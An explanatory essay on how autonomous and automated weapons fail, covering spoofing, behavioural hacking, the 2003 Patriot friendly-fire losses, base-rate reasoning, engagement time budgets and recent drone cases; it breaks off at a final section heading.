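# How autonomous weapons fail against an enemy: spoofing, behavioural hacking and interactions between opposing systems

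## What autonomous weapons are, and what an enemy adds to the risk

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines these weapons in almost the same words. People design the weapon, write the criteria for what counts as a target, and choose when and where to launch it, but they do not choose the particular truck, radar or person it hits. The International Committee of the Red Cross stresses that the user may not know the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved.

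Armed forces want autonomy mainly because missiles and rockets can arrive faster than a crew can deal with them one by one, and because a weapon that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams the radio by drowning its signal in noise. Autonomy also brings the risk of an unintended engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that the operators did not mean to attack. The attack may hit civilians or the operators' own side (fratricide), and when tension between two states is high, it could start fighting that neither government wanted. These failures can happen without an opponent, but an opponent can also cause them deliberately, and they can arise when both sides have automated weapons that react to each other.

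### From sensor to strike

The weapon's camera, radar or radio receiver first collects data about the surroundings. The weapon also has to work out its own position, usually from satellite navigation (GNSS, which includes GPS and Galileo) or by matching the ground below against stored images of the terrain. Software then compares the sensor data with the kinds of object on its target list. An older anti-radar weapon may do this with a simple rule about the signals that certain radars emit. A newer drone usually carries a neural network, a program that has learned from many example images and gives each object in view a score for categories such as "tank" or "truck".

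A decision rule turns the score into an action. The rule may require the score to be above a threshold and the target to be inside a permitted area. An air-defence weapon may also check that the aircraft has sent no friendly reply over IFF (identification friend or foe, a radio exchange that identifies friendly aircraft). If the conditions hold, the weapon fires at the target or steers into it, correcting its aim from new sensor data until impact.

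Designers have to compromise when they set the threshold, because a lower one makes the weapon miss fewer real targets but attack more wrong objects. An error in one step also carries into later steps. A drone that miscalculates its position will apply its permitted area to the wrong piece of ground, however well the rest of its software works. Every step relies on data from an environment that the enemy partly controls.

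### Approval, supervision or neither

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre (2016) distinguishes three kinds of human control. In practice, they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing.

Under approval, a weapon attacks only after a person approves the target. The US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM), which protects military bases, finds and tracks incoming rounds by itself and blocks firing into the sky around friendly aircraft, but the gun fires only after an operator has verified the target and pressed a button. A Ukrainian interceptor drone described in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) also needs approval. The operator clicks on a target in the software, and the interceptor flies out and homes in on it.

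A supervised autonomous weapon attacks unless someone stops it. The US Patriot air-defence system works this way in its auto-fire mode. Once the crew has brought the battery to "ready", it engages any active threat without further approval, while the crew watches and can halt it.

The Harpy is an Israeli munition that destroys radars. Its operators need only a general idea of where enemy radars may be. After launch, it can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and it dives into a radar when it finds one. Its operators may have no way to call it back.

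Scharre compares the Harpy with the HARM, a US missile that also homes in on radars but flies for only about four and a half minutes and must be launched towards a known or likely target. If the same fault made both mistake a civilian transmitter for an enemy radar, the HARM would hit the transmitter only if it lay within the missile's narrow view during those few minutes. The Harpy would have hours to come across it. Each weapon could make the mistake only once, because it destroys itself, but a reusable drone with several missiles could repeat it until it ran out of ammunition.

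Scharre calls this quantity damage potential, meaning the harm a weapon could do between the moment it begins to fail and the moment a person can correct it. It grows with the size of the warhead, the range, the amount of ammunition on board and the speed of engagements. Human control shortens the interval but does not guarantee that the first shot is right. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, and crews were at the controls both times.

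### Failure without an enemy

Scharre uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident" to explain why such weapons would sometimes fail even when used carefully. Perrow introduced the term for a failure that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually produce. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily follow. In a tightly coupled system, one failure sets off the next, with little time for anyone to intervene.

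The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag on the control panel hid the light that would have shown it was closed. Then a pressure valve opened, as it should have, but stuck open. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one.

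Software adds hidden faults. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at those rates some 2,000 to 10,000 errors would remain. Most would presumably do no harm, but nobody can test every combination of states to find the harmful errors.

Common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many units fail in the same way at once, matters especially for weapons because identical weapons run identical software. Suppose an army fields 1,000 identical drones, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day. If the faults are independent, the army should expect about one bad attack a day and will practically never see fifty. If they all stem from one flaw triggered by a rare condition, the average is the same, but the army will see no bad attacks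 on about 999 days in 1,000 and a thousand on the remaining day. Soldiers make mistakes too, perhaps more of them, but as Scharre points out, thousands of soldiers will hardly ever make exactly the same mistake.

Normal accident theory is limited as a guide to policy because it doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. It holds that they are inevitable over a long enough time, but flying and nuclear power have both become much safer since Perrow's early cases. Scharre accepts this, and also that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. He worries about how large a rare failure could become before anyone stopped it.

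### What an enemy adds

Everyone who works at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, but in war an enemy is looking for the rare condition that makes a weapon fail. An enemy who discovered the flaw in those 1,000 drones could create that condition whenever it suited them, and the one-in-a-thousand figure from peacetime testing would no longer describe the risk.

Scharre lists six sources of failure that come with an adversary: incomplete information, a faster pace of interactions, unanticipated interactions between opposing systems, hacking, spoofing and behavioural hacking. Information is incomplete because opponents hide their forces and intentions, and neither side can trust what the other says. The pace rises because whoever hesitates may lose, which leaves less time for checking. Unanticipated interactions arise because rivals do not show each other their software, so nobody can test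 the two systems together before they meet. Automated trading programs have the same problem, and they at least worsened the 2010 "flash crash" on the US stock market.

These pressures would exist even if neither side tampered with the other's machines. Hacking, spoofing and behavioural hacking are deliberate attacks, and a hypothetical drone can illustrate the differences between them. The drone patrols a valley, attacks military trucks inside a box on its map, and ignores everything outside it. It also turns towards any gunfire and circles the spot for ten minutes.

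An enemy who hacks this drone gets into its software and changes it, for instance by redrawing the box to cover the owner's own supply road. An enemy who spoofs the drone leaves the program alone and feeds it false data. False satellite signals could make the drone miscalculate its position by several kilometres, so that the program applies the correct box to the wrong ground. Behavioural hacking exploits the way the unaltered program responds to accurate data. After watching the drone for a week, the enemy knows about the ten minutes and has someone fire a few real shots from an empty hillside whenever trucks need to cross the valley.

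Each kind of attack needs a different defence. Protecting the software helps against hacking, and comparing one sensor with another helps against spoofing. Against behavioural hacking, the owner has to change the rule the enemy exploits, but then loses the rule's benefit. For example, a drone that no longer turns towards gunfire will miss real attackers. The categories sometimes overlap, since a dummy truck both presents a false target and exploits a predictable reaction to trucks.

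Ordinary hacking is the most familiar of these threats. An attacker can plant malware, hostile code that reaches the weapon through a software update, a maintenance computer or a tampered component and may lie dormant until a chosen moment. An attacker can also take control by getting past the protection on the radio link and sending commands that the weapon accepts as its owner's. Scharre gives a civilian example from 2015, when two hackers revealed that they could take over the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. With weapons, one weakness may let an attacker into every unit of the same type. A soldier can dismiss an order to attack friendly forces as a ruse, but software with no check for such an order will carry it out. Removing the radio link stops attackers from using it during flight, but it leaves any malware already on board and removes the owner's means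 of stopping the weapon.

All six entries on the list are plausible, but in 2016 most of the evidence for them came from cases that did not involve autonomous weapons, such as a false alarm in the Soviet nuclear warning system, a stock-market crash and hacked cars. Scharre wrote at the time that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", with the Harpy as an exception.

### Deployment in late 2026

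Both armies in Ukraine routinely use last-mile autonomy, in which a person designates the target and software guides the drone through the final approach. It has spread because jamming cuts the link to many radio-controlled drones before they arrive, and a drone that has already locked on can finish the attack without that link. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a Ukrainian drone whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres; dozens of Ukrainian units already use it. Its maker, The Fourth Law, also sells the guidance module separately, from $150, and claims that it raises hit rates two to five times, as Hindustan Times reports.

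In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry was then testing systems from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. The ministry says a human still makes the decision to strike. Both the hit rates and the tenfold rise are claims by parties with something to sell or defend, though the upward trend is not in doubt.

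Ukraine can send its Hornet drones towards a rough target area over 100 miles away and leave the software to find Russian military vehicles there, according to an analyst at the defence publisher Janes cited in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*. The Harpy searches for radars in the same way. Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) reports that Russia's V2U drone has selected targets independently in combat. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim that would put the first deaths from such drones much earlier, around mid-2024, when Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*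 traces the claim to a Ukrainian drone developer.

The best-documented case is a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which The New York Times reconstructed in an investigation published that August. As Hindustan Times retells it, operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones had cameras but no radio link to an operator. On the approach, one drone's software chose its own aim point, most likely the propane tanks that its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

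The drone's onboard computer is better evidence than its missing antenna that no person chose the target. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* observes, a drone without an antenna might simply follow a programmed route. The computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin module that costs a few hundred dollars. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, explains that the module was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of target. These findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts. The Times's reporters saw similar modules in the wreckage of two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study of Russian drones, called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone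 with fully autonomous targeting, though in Rzeczpospolita's version she adds that this depends on the findings holding up.

The lack of encryption also means that anyone who recovers an intact module learns which landmarks the drone navigates by and which shapes it attacks, and could use this to deceive the next drone.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* attributes the miss to the drone's failure to get around a building near the petrol station. Nobody has shown that jamming, spoofing or any other enemy interference caused it. The strike is therefore good evidence that an army has deployed weapons that pick targets by category in a city, but it provides no evidence that an enemy made one fail.

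Such flights have continued. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says in UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* that dozens of drones of the same type, the Molniya, navigate and find targets on their own in the Zaporizhzhia sector every day. By December the analyst Rob Lee, in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), was also describing AI-equipped drones over Kyiv and Russian plans to build AI into more long-range weapons in 2027. He added that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. Ukraine has tested fully autonomous systems against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Digital Trends reports that, according to Ukraine's former defence minister, those tests killed no civilians.

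## Acting on incomplete information

When real targets are rare, a weapon can classify almost every object correctly and still misidentify a large share of those it attacks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US-led coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while its Patriot batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

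### Why accurate identification still gives false alarms

Suppose the Patriot software recognises 95% of enemy missiles and mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties. Both rates are hypothetical, but the totals of about 41,000 sorties and nine missiles are real. The software would correctly flag about 8.6 of the missiles and wrongly flag about 4.1 aircraft. About a third of its alarms would be false, even though it had classified more than 99.9% of the flights correctly.

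Bayes' rule gives the general form:

P(hostile | alarm) = (d × h) / (d × h + f × (1 − h))

The left side is the chance that an object the software has flagged is hostile. On the right, h is the share of all objects that are hostile (here 9 in 41,009), d is the share of hostile objects that the software flags, and f is the share of friendly objects that it flags. With the numbers above, the chance is 68%. The table changes one number at a time.

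| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 4.1 | 32% |
| The software recognises all nine missiles | 9.0 | 4.1 | 31% |
| Ten times fewer false identifications | 8.6 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Ten times more false identifications | 8.6 | 41 | 83% |
| Ten times as many enemy missiles | 85.5 | 4.1 | 5% |

Recognising every missile would hardly help, because the false alarms all come from friendly flights, which vastly outnumber the missiles. The example slightly overstates this imbalance because it leaves out another six Iraqi missiles, which Patriot crews let pass because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Including them would bring the total to 15 missiles and the share of alarms that are false to 22%.

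The last row shows why software that works well in one war may be dangerous in another. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this happened to the Patriot. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for over 35 years, was told by an engineer at one of the main contractors that the firing logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard's designers expected it to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly objects to confuse with a warhead. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there may be friendly aircraft.

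Whether a crew should fire at odds of 68% depends on how much harm each mistake would do. In the example, firing does less harm on average if a missile that gets through would do at least half as much damage as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Commanders in 2003 feared chemical warheads, so a crew could reasonably have fired on those odds, but crews who always did so would have shot down about four friendly aircraft.

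### How an enemy worsens the odds

An enemy can hide its missiles, for instance by flying them low so that radars pick them up late. If the software recognised only half of them, it would raise 4.5 true alarms and still 4.1 false ones. The defender might then loosen the criteria for what counts as a missile. If this brought recognition back to 95% but tripled the false identifications, the software would flag about 12 friendly aircraft along with the 8.6 missiles.

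An enemy can also imitate friendly aircraft by copying their routes, speeds or radio replies. Even the suspicion of this does damage if it makes crews stop trusting friendly replies. If the IFF check normally removes nine out of ten false alarms, that loss of trust would raise the 4.1 false alarms to 41.

Finally, an enemy can send up large numbers of objects that are hard to identify, such as cheap drones or decoys. If it sent up 500 and the software mistook 2% of them for missiles, that would add ten false alarms. Most would only waste interceptors, but the crew would also have less time to look at each contact and would be more likely to misjudge a friendly one.

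*Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) describes a similar case in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. A US carrier group had been fighting off a sustained attack by Houthi drones and missiles. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg then mistook an American F/A-18F fighter for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down. Both airmen ejected and survived. The cruiser almost shot down a second fighter. Investigators found many causes, some systemic, so the Houthi attack alone does not explain the mistake.

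### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into how a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. As the aircraft began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, received no reply, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

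The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The inquiry board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

IFF should have prevented the shot, but the aircraft and the battery both had problems with it. The battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 query, but the Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's IFF equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

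The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may explain the missing codes. The delay also left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace, which was meant to back up IFF and would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

An identification friend or foe (IFF) reply can show that an aircraft is friendly, but silence does not show that it is hostile. The weight air-defence crews should give silence depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. If one friendly aircraft in a hundred fails to reply and a missile never replies, silence multiplies the odds that the contact is a missile rather than a friendly aircraft by 100. If one in five fails to reply, silence multiplies those odds by only five. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, "performed very poorly" in Iraq,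 as it had in many training exercises, so crews should have given silence little weight.

Within days, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot thought it belonged to an enemy battery and destroyed it, Scharre reports. Nobody was hurt. In his last email home, the Navy pilot Nathan White named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April, a Patriot shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala and killed him.

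Hawley traces White's death to a precaution taken after the loss of the Tornado. Commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he did not know, or did not remember, that in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire. Hawley thinks the interceptor, which carries its own seeker for the final approach, detected no missile and homed in on White's F/A-18.

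US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this version, one battery mistook the jet for a missile, and the command centre accepted the identification. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the others involved more confident, and the centre ordered two launches. The two accounts differ on whether the track was a phantom or the jet, and on whether anyone meant to fire. An earlier report by Hawley (2007), *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, also refers to a misclassified F/A-18, but the public evidence does not settle which account is right.

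If Central Command is right, the crews counted the same evidence twice. Suppose one battery's report multiplies the odds of a missile by 100. Two reports would multiply them by 10,000 only if the batteries' errors were independent. Two identical systems tracking the same aircraft can easily make the same error, in which case the second report adds almost no evidence.

### What investigators concluded

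Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that Hawley calls unacceptable. With so few engagements, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. The two losses amount to only one per 20,000 sorties. Since a single sortie could pass several of the 60 or so Patriot units, the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare error would have produced some losses.

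Besides the IFF failures, the board criticised the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. It found that a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own headquarters. It also thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

Hawley's team also looked for earlier reasons why the crews had trusted the system so much. Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully correct this and operator training did not cover it. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them more in routine drills than in judgement. According to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years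 training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

*Machine Failing* (2024) also uses the Patriot losses, along with the USS Vincennes' shoot-down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. The physicist Theodore Postol pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the Iraqi air force was grounded, so there was no reason to fire at any aeroplane. His point about base rates is sound, but it would not have saved the Tornado by itself, because the software had classified the aircraft as a missile.

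Air defences still appear to make such mistakes. On 2 March 2026, the US Air Force lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait to what Newdick, writing the same day, called apparent friendly fire. All six crew members survived. The cause was not yet known, so the incident is not evidence for or against any particular weakness in automated identification.

### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles. Its satellites had actually detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre's book *Army of None* recounts that the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation because its forces had shot down an airliner bound for Seoul three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

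The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He reported a malfunction instead, because he judged that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles and that the new computer system had probably made an error.

In terms of Bayes' rule, Petrov combined the alarm with two other pieces of information. A real first strike would almost certainly have involved far more missiles, while a faulty system could easily report five, so the small number pointed to an error. He also allowed for a high rate of false alarms in a system with little track record. His reasoning was good but could have been wrong, because an enemy who knew that Soviet officers dismissed reports of small attacks could have started with a small attack.

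The Soviet leadership had a hotline to Washington, but Scharre explains that a call would not have settled whether the attack was real, because US officials would have denied it whether or not they had launched one. Soviet leaders also had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate before any missiles landed. Nobody knows what they would have done if Petrov had passed on the warning as real.

Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* describes a similar decision during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. US warships were dropping practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans did not know that it carried nuclear torpedoes. The crew had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days, and many on board believed they were under attack. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, disagreed and refused to consent to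 a launch. Soviet procedure required his agreement, so the crew did not fire the torpedoes.

### Can a person serve as a fail-safe?

Keeping a person between the alarm and the weapon does not always prevent a mistaken shot, though the Petrov case is a popular argument for doing so. A Patriot crew approved the shot at the Tornado, and an officer's order set off the launch at the F/A-18.

Petrov and Arkhipov had reasons for doubt that did not depend on the alarm itself, but the Patriot crews had very few. According to MIT Technology Review, their computers had already processed the radar data, and the screen showed only the conclusion, as an icon for each type of object. A crew with no wider picture of the airspace can do little more than accept the computer's classification. Hawley also found that the Patriot units' culture taught people to react quickly and trust the system without question.

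Psychologists call the resulting error automation bias. Hawley defines it as over-reliance on automation, which makes people monitor a system less carefully and accept its recommendations without thinking. Long periods of reliable operation encourage it. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Suppose that, in the first example, one crew rejects 90% of false alarms and mistakenly rejects 5% of real ones. On average, it will shoot at 8.1 missiles and 0.4 friendly aircraft. A second crew approves 95% of all alarms, real or false. It will shoot at the same 8.1 missiles but at 3.9 friendly aircraft. A person approves every shot in both cases, so both crews comply with a rule that merely requires human approval.

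Hawley's diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on a retrospective study of the two shoot-downs, based on official documents, interviews and observations of training. His team did not compare crews who trusted the software with crews who did not, so its findings cannot show how many losses automation bias caused. There is also no public record of how often Patriot crews correctly overruled a false alarm, because nobody holds an inquiry when an aircraft lands safely. The Cold War cases are skewed the other way, since they became famous because someone's doubts proved correct.

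People also misidentify aircraft when they have no automated verdict to trust. In 1994, two US F-15 pilots over northern Iraq tried and failed to identify two helicopters electronically. They flew past to look at them, mistook them for Iraqi gunships, and shot them down. The helicopters were American Black Hawks, and all 26 people on board died. As Newdick recounts, the crew of a US radar aircraft knew that Black Hawks were in the area but did not tell the pilots.

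Scharre's narrower argument, that human control limits the potential damage, fits the Patriot record better. A fully autonomous battery might have shot at the next aircraft that descended on a similar path with a broken IFF transponder. In training, Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a crew, so the argument remains untested, but it does not assume that the crew judges individual targets well.

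After 2003, the Army changed its training, and trainees now practise similar incidents and learn to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, and that operators still made the same kinds of mistake when tests departed from the script. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so Hawley judged that the rule effectively removed the Patriot from combat.

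## Engagements faster than people can supervise

Warships also have little time to respond to a missile flying only a few metres above the sea, because the earth's curvature hides it until it is close. A radar can first detect the missile at a distance of roughly 4.1 × (√a + √b) kilometres, where a and b are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar at 15 metres can detect a missile at 5 metres from about 25 km away. Raising the radar to 30 metres adds less than 7 km.

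A missile flying at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, covers 25 km in about 83 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes about 28 seconds. In either case, the crew has only part of that time to decide.

### The time budget

The ship has to hit the missile some way off, because debris travelling at that speed can still do damage. Suppose that the interception must happen at least 4 km away and that the interceptor averages 800 metres per second. Suppose also that the radar needs five seconds to detect the missile and establish a track, and that classification takes another five. These values are illustrative, since real ones are mostly secret and vary between ships. The time left for a person is then:

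time for a person = (R − m) / v − m / u − s

Here R is the distance at which the radar first sees the missile, m is the minimum interception distance, v and u are the speeds of the missile and the interceptor, and s is the time needed to detect and classify the missile.

| Step | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile comes within 4 km | after 70 s | after 23 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −5 s | −5 s |
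| Detection and tracking | −5 s | −5 s |
| Classification | −5 s | −5 s |
| Left for a person | 55 s | 8 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the operator's time to decide by about 85%, to eight seconds, because the other steps take as long as before. An alert operator can press a button in that time but can hardly consult anyone. If four missiles arrive together and each needs its own approval, the operator has two seconds for each.

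The crew may also want time for a second shot if the first one misses. If they allow three seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit, a person still has 44 seconds against the slower missile. Against the faster one, the ship would have to launch its first interceptor about one second after the missile appeared, before the radar had established a track, so it would do better to fire several interceptors at once.

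In *Trust in the Machine*, US Navy commander Montgomery (2019) imagines such an attack on an American destroyer near a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea. The missiles arrive at Mach 3, the crew has less than five seconds when the alarm sounds, and the ship is lost because its weapons were waiting for an operator's permission. Montgomery wrote the story to argue for trusting automation more, but the timing is realistic. At 1,000 metres per second, roughly Mach 3, the formula gives a person six seconds. She also recognises the opposite danger, that China could mistake one accidental launch from the destroyer for an attack.

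### Automatic defence modes

The destroyer in the story carries Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Aegis can detect and classify an object, choose a weapon and launch it without anyone intervening. The crew sets this up with if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. A rule can refer to an object's distance, altitude, speed and course, how close it will pass to the ship, and its reply to an IFF query. For example, a rule might cover anything that flies below 30 metres, moves faster than 250 metres per second, heads for the ship and gives no friendly reply.

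The crew writes the rules before a deployment, using intelligence about threats in the region, and should revise them when the ship moves elsewhere. People still make judgements, but they make them days or weeks before an engagement and about a category of objects.

In practice, as Montgomery explains, the US Navy puts a person back into the firing sequence. The rules make Aegis stop before firing, and a separate switch with a physical key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, disables the missile launchers. The Aegis operators she interviewed said this was because they regarded the decision to kill as the captain's responsibility and did not trust the automatic mode enough. Crews do not fully understand how the rules interact, and in turbulent air or near a coast the radar can show objects that do not exist or miss real ones.

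Montgomery concludes that using people to compensate for a system they distrust becomes more dangerous as missiles get faster. She is right about the danger to the ship, but the operators still have the same reasons for caution, because faster missiles don't make the rules easier to understand or the radar more reliable.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence, leaves even less time for a person to approve each shot. Its shells are effective only within a couple of kilometres, a distance that a missile flying at 900 metres per second covers in about two seconds. In automatic mode the gun searches, tracks and fires by itself, so the crew's main decision is whether to switch that mode on. The Patriot also has an auto-fire mode because there can be too little time to approve each shot.

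### How damage grows before anyone intervenes

A weapon that fires too quickly for a person to check each shot can also make several mistakes before anyone stops it. Scharre's idea of damage potential can be written as a simple product:

wrong attacks = n × r × T

The number of units that share the fault is n, the rate at which each one attacks is r, and the time until someone intervenes is T. Ammunition limits the total number of attacks.

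Suppose ten air-defence batteries run the same faulty software, which classifies friendly drones as hostile. If each battery fires three times a minute and the crews take two minutes to notice and stop the firing, the batteries make 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 wrong attacks. If the crews took five minutes, the same calculation would give 150, but batteries with eight missiles each would run out after 80. If the crews had to approve every shot and each recognised the mistake after its first, there would be ten wrong attacks.

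This is a worst case, because it assumes that all ten batteries meet the condition that triggers the fault at about the same time and that enough friendly drones are within range. The figure for crews approving each shot is optimistic, because it assumes that each crew learns what it has hit before it approves another.

T includes the time needed to notice that something is wrong, understand it and get a command through. Scharre compares supervised autonomy with a self-driving car that has a steering wheel. The wheel adds real protection in a slow car with an attentive driver, but he argues that at motorway speed in dense traffic it gives only an illusion of control, particularly if the driver has stopped paying attention.

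Scharre also describes a sudden handover that went badly. In 2009, ice disabled the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, and the aircraft was still flying normally. But they did not understand what the aircraft was doing and made a series of errors that stalled it. All 228 people on board died. He puts part of the blame on poor displays and automation that was hard to follow.

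### A drone boat that the tow captain could not stop

Slow machines can also escape supervision if the person nearest to them cannot stop them. On 23 June 2025, the US Navy was towing uncrewed boats out of a harbour in California for a test when one of them accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the accident. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not say whether a person or a technical malfunction had caused the command. Rescuers pulled the captain out of the water, and he declined medical attention.

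According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released the safety lock on the boat's autonomy mode. In that mode, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, but the boat was still tied to the towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side until the towboat overturned.

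The captain had no way to take control. The drone then turned back towards him in the water, for reasons that remain unclear, and the captain of another boat steered between them. A third boat picked him up about three minutes after the drone first moved. Afterwards, the boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of which mode they were in.

Reuters found that in a second test a few weeks later, one drone boat stalled, and another ran into its side and jumped over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software problem. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software from other companies.

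In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) uses the capsizing to argue that faster systems make it harder for people to detect and correct errors. The accident is weak evidence for this. The captain knew at once that something was wrong, and three minutes is long enough to press a stop button, but he didn't have one. The accident is better evidence that T depends on who holds the controls. The boat was unarmed, but the same delay in an armed boat would have left time for several attacks.

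In another accident, people were responsible for stopping the machine but reacted too slowly. A malfunctioning Navy drone hit the cruiser USS Chancellorsville off California in November 2013, slightly injuring two sailors and causing $30 million in damage. According to Claims Journal (2014), the Navy's report faulted the captain and three of the crew for not doing enough to stop the crash and found that the control tower on shore had reacted slowly.

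### Why states may give up supervision

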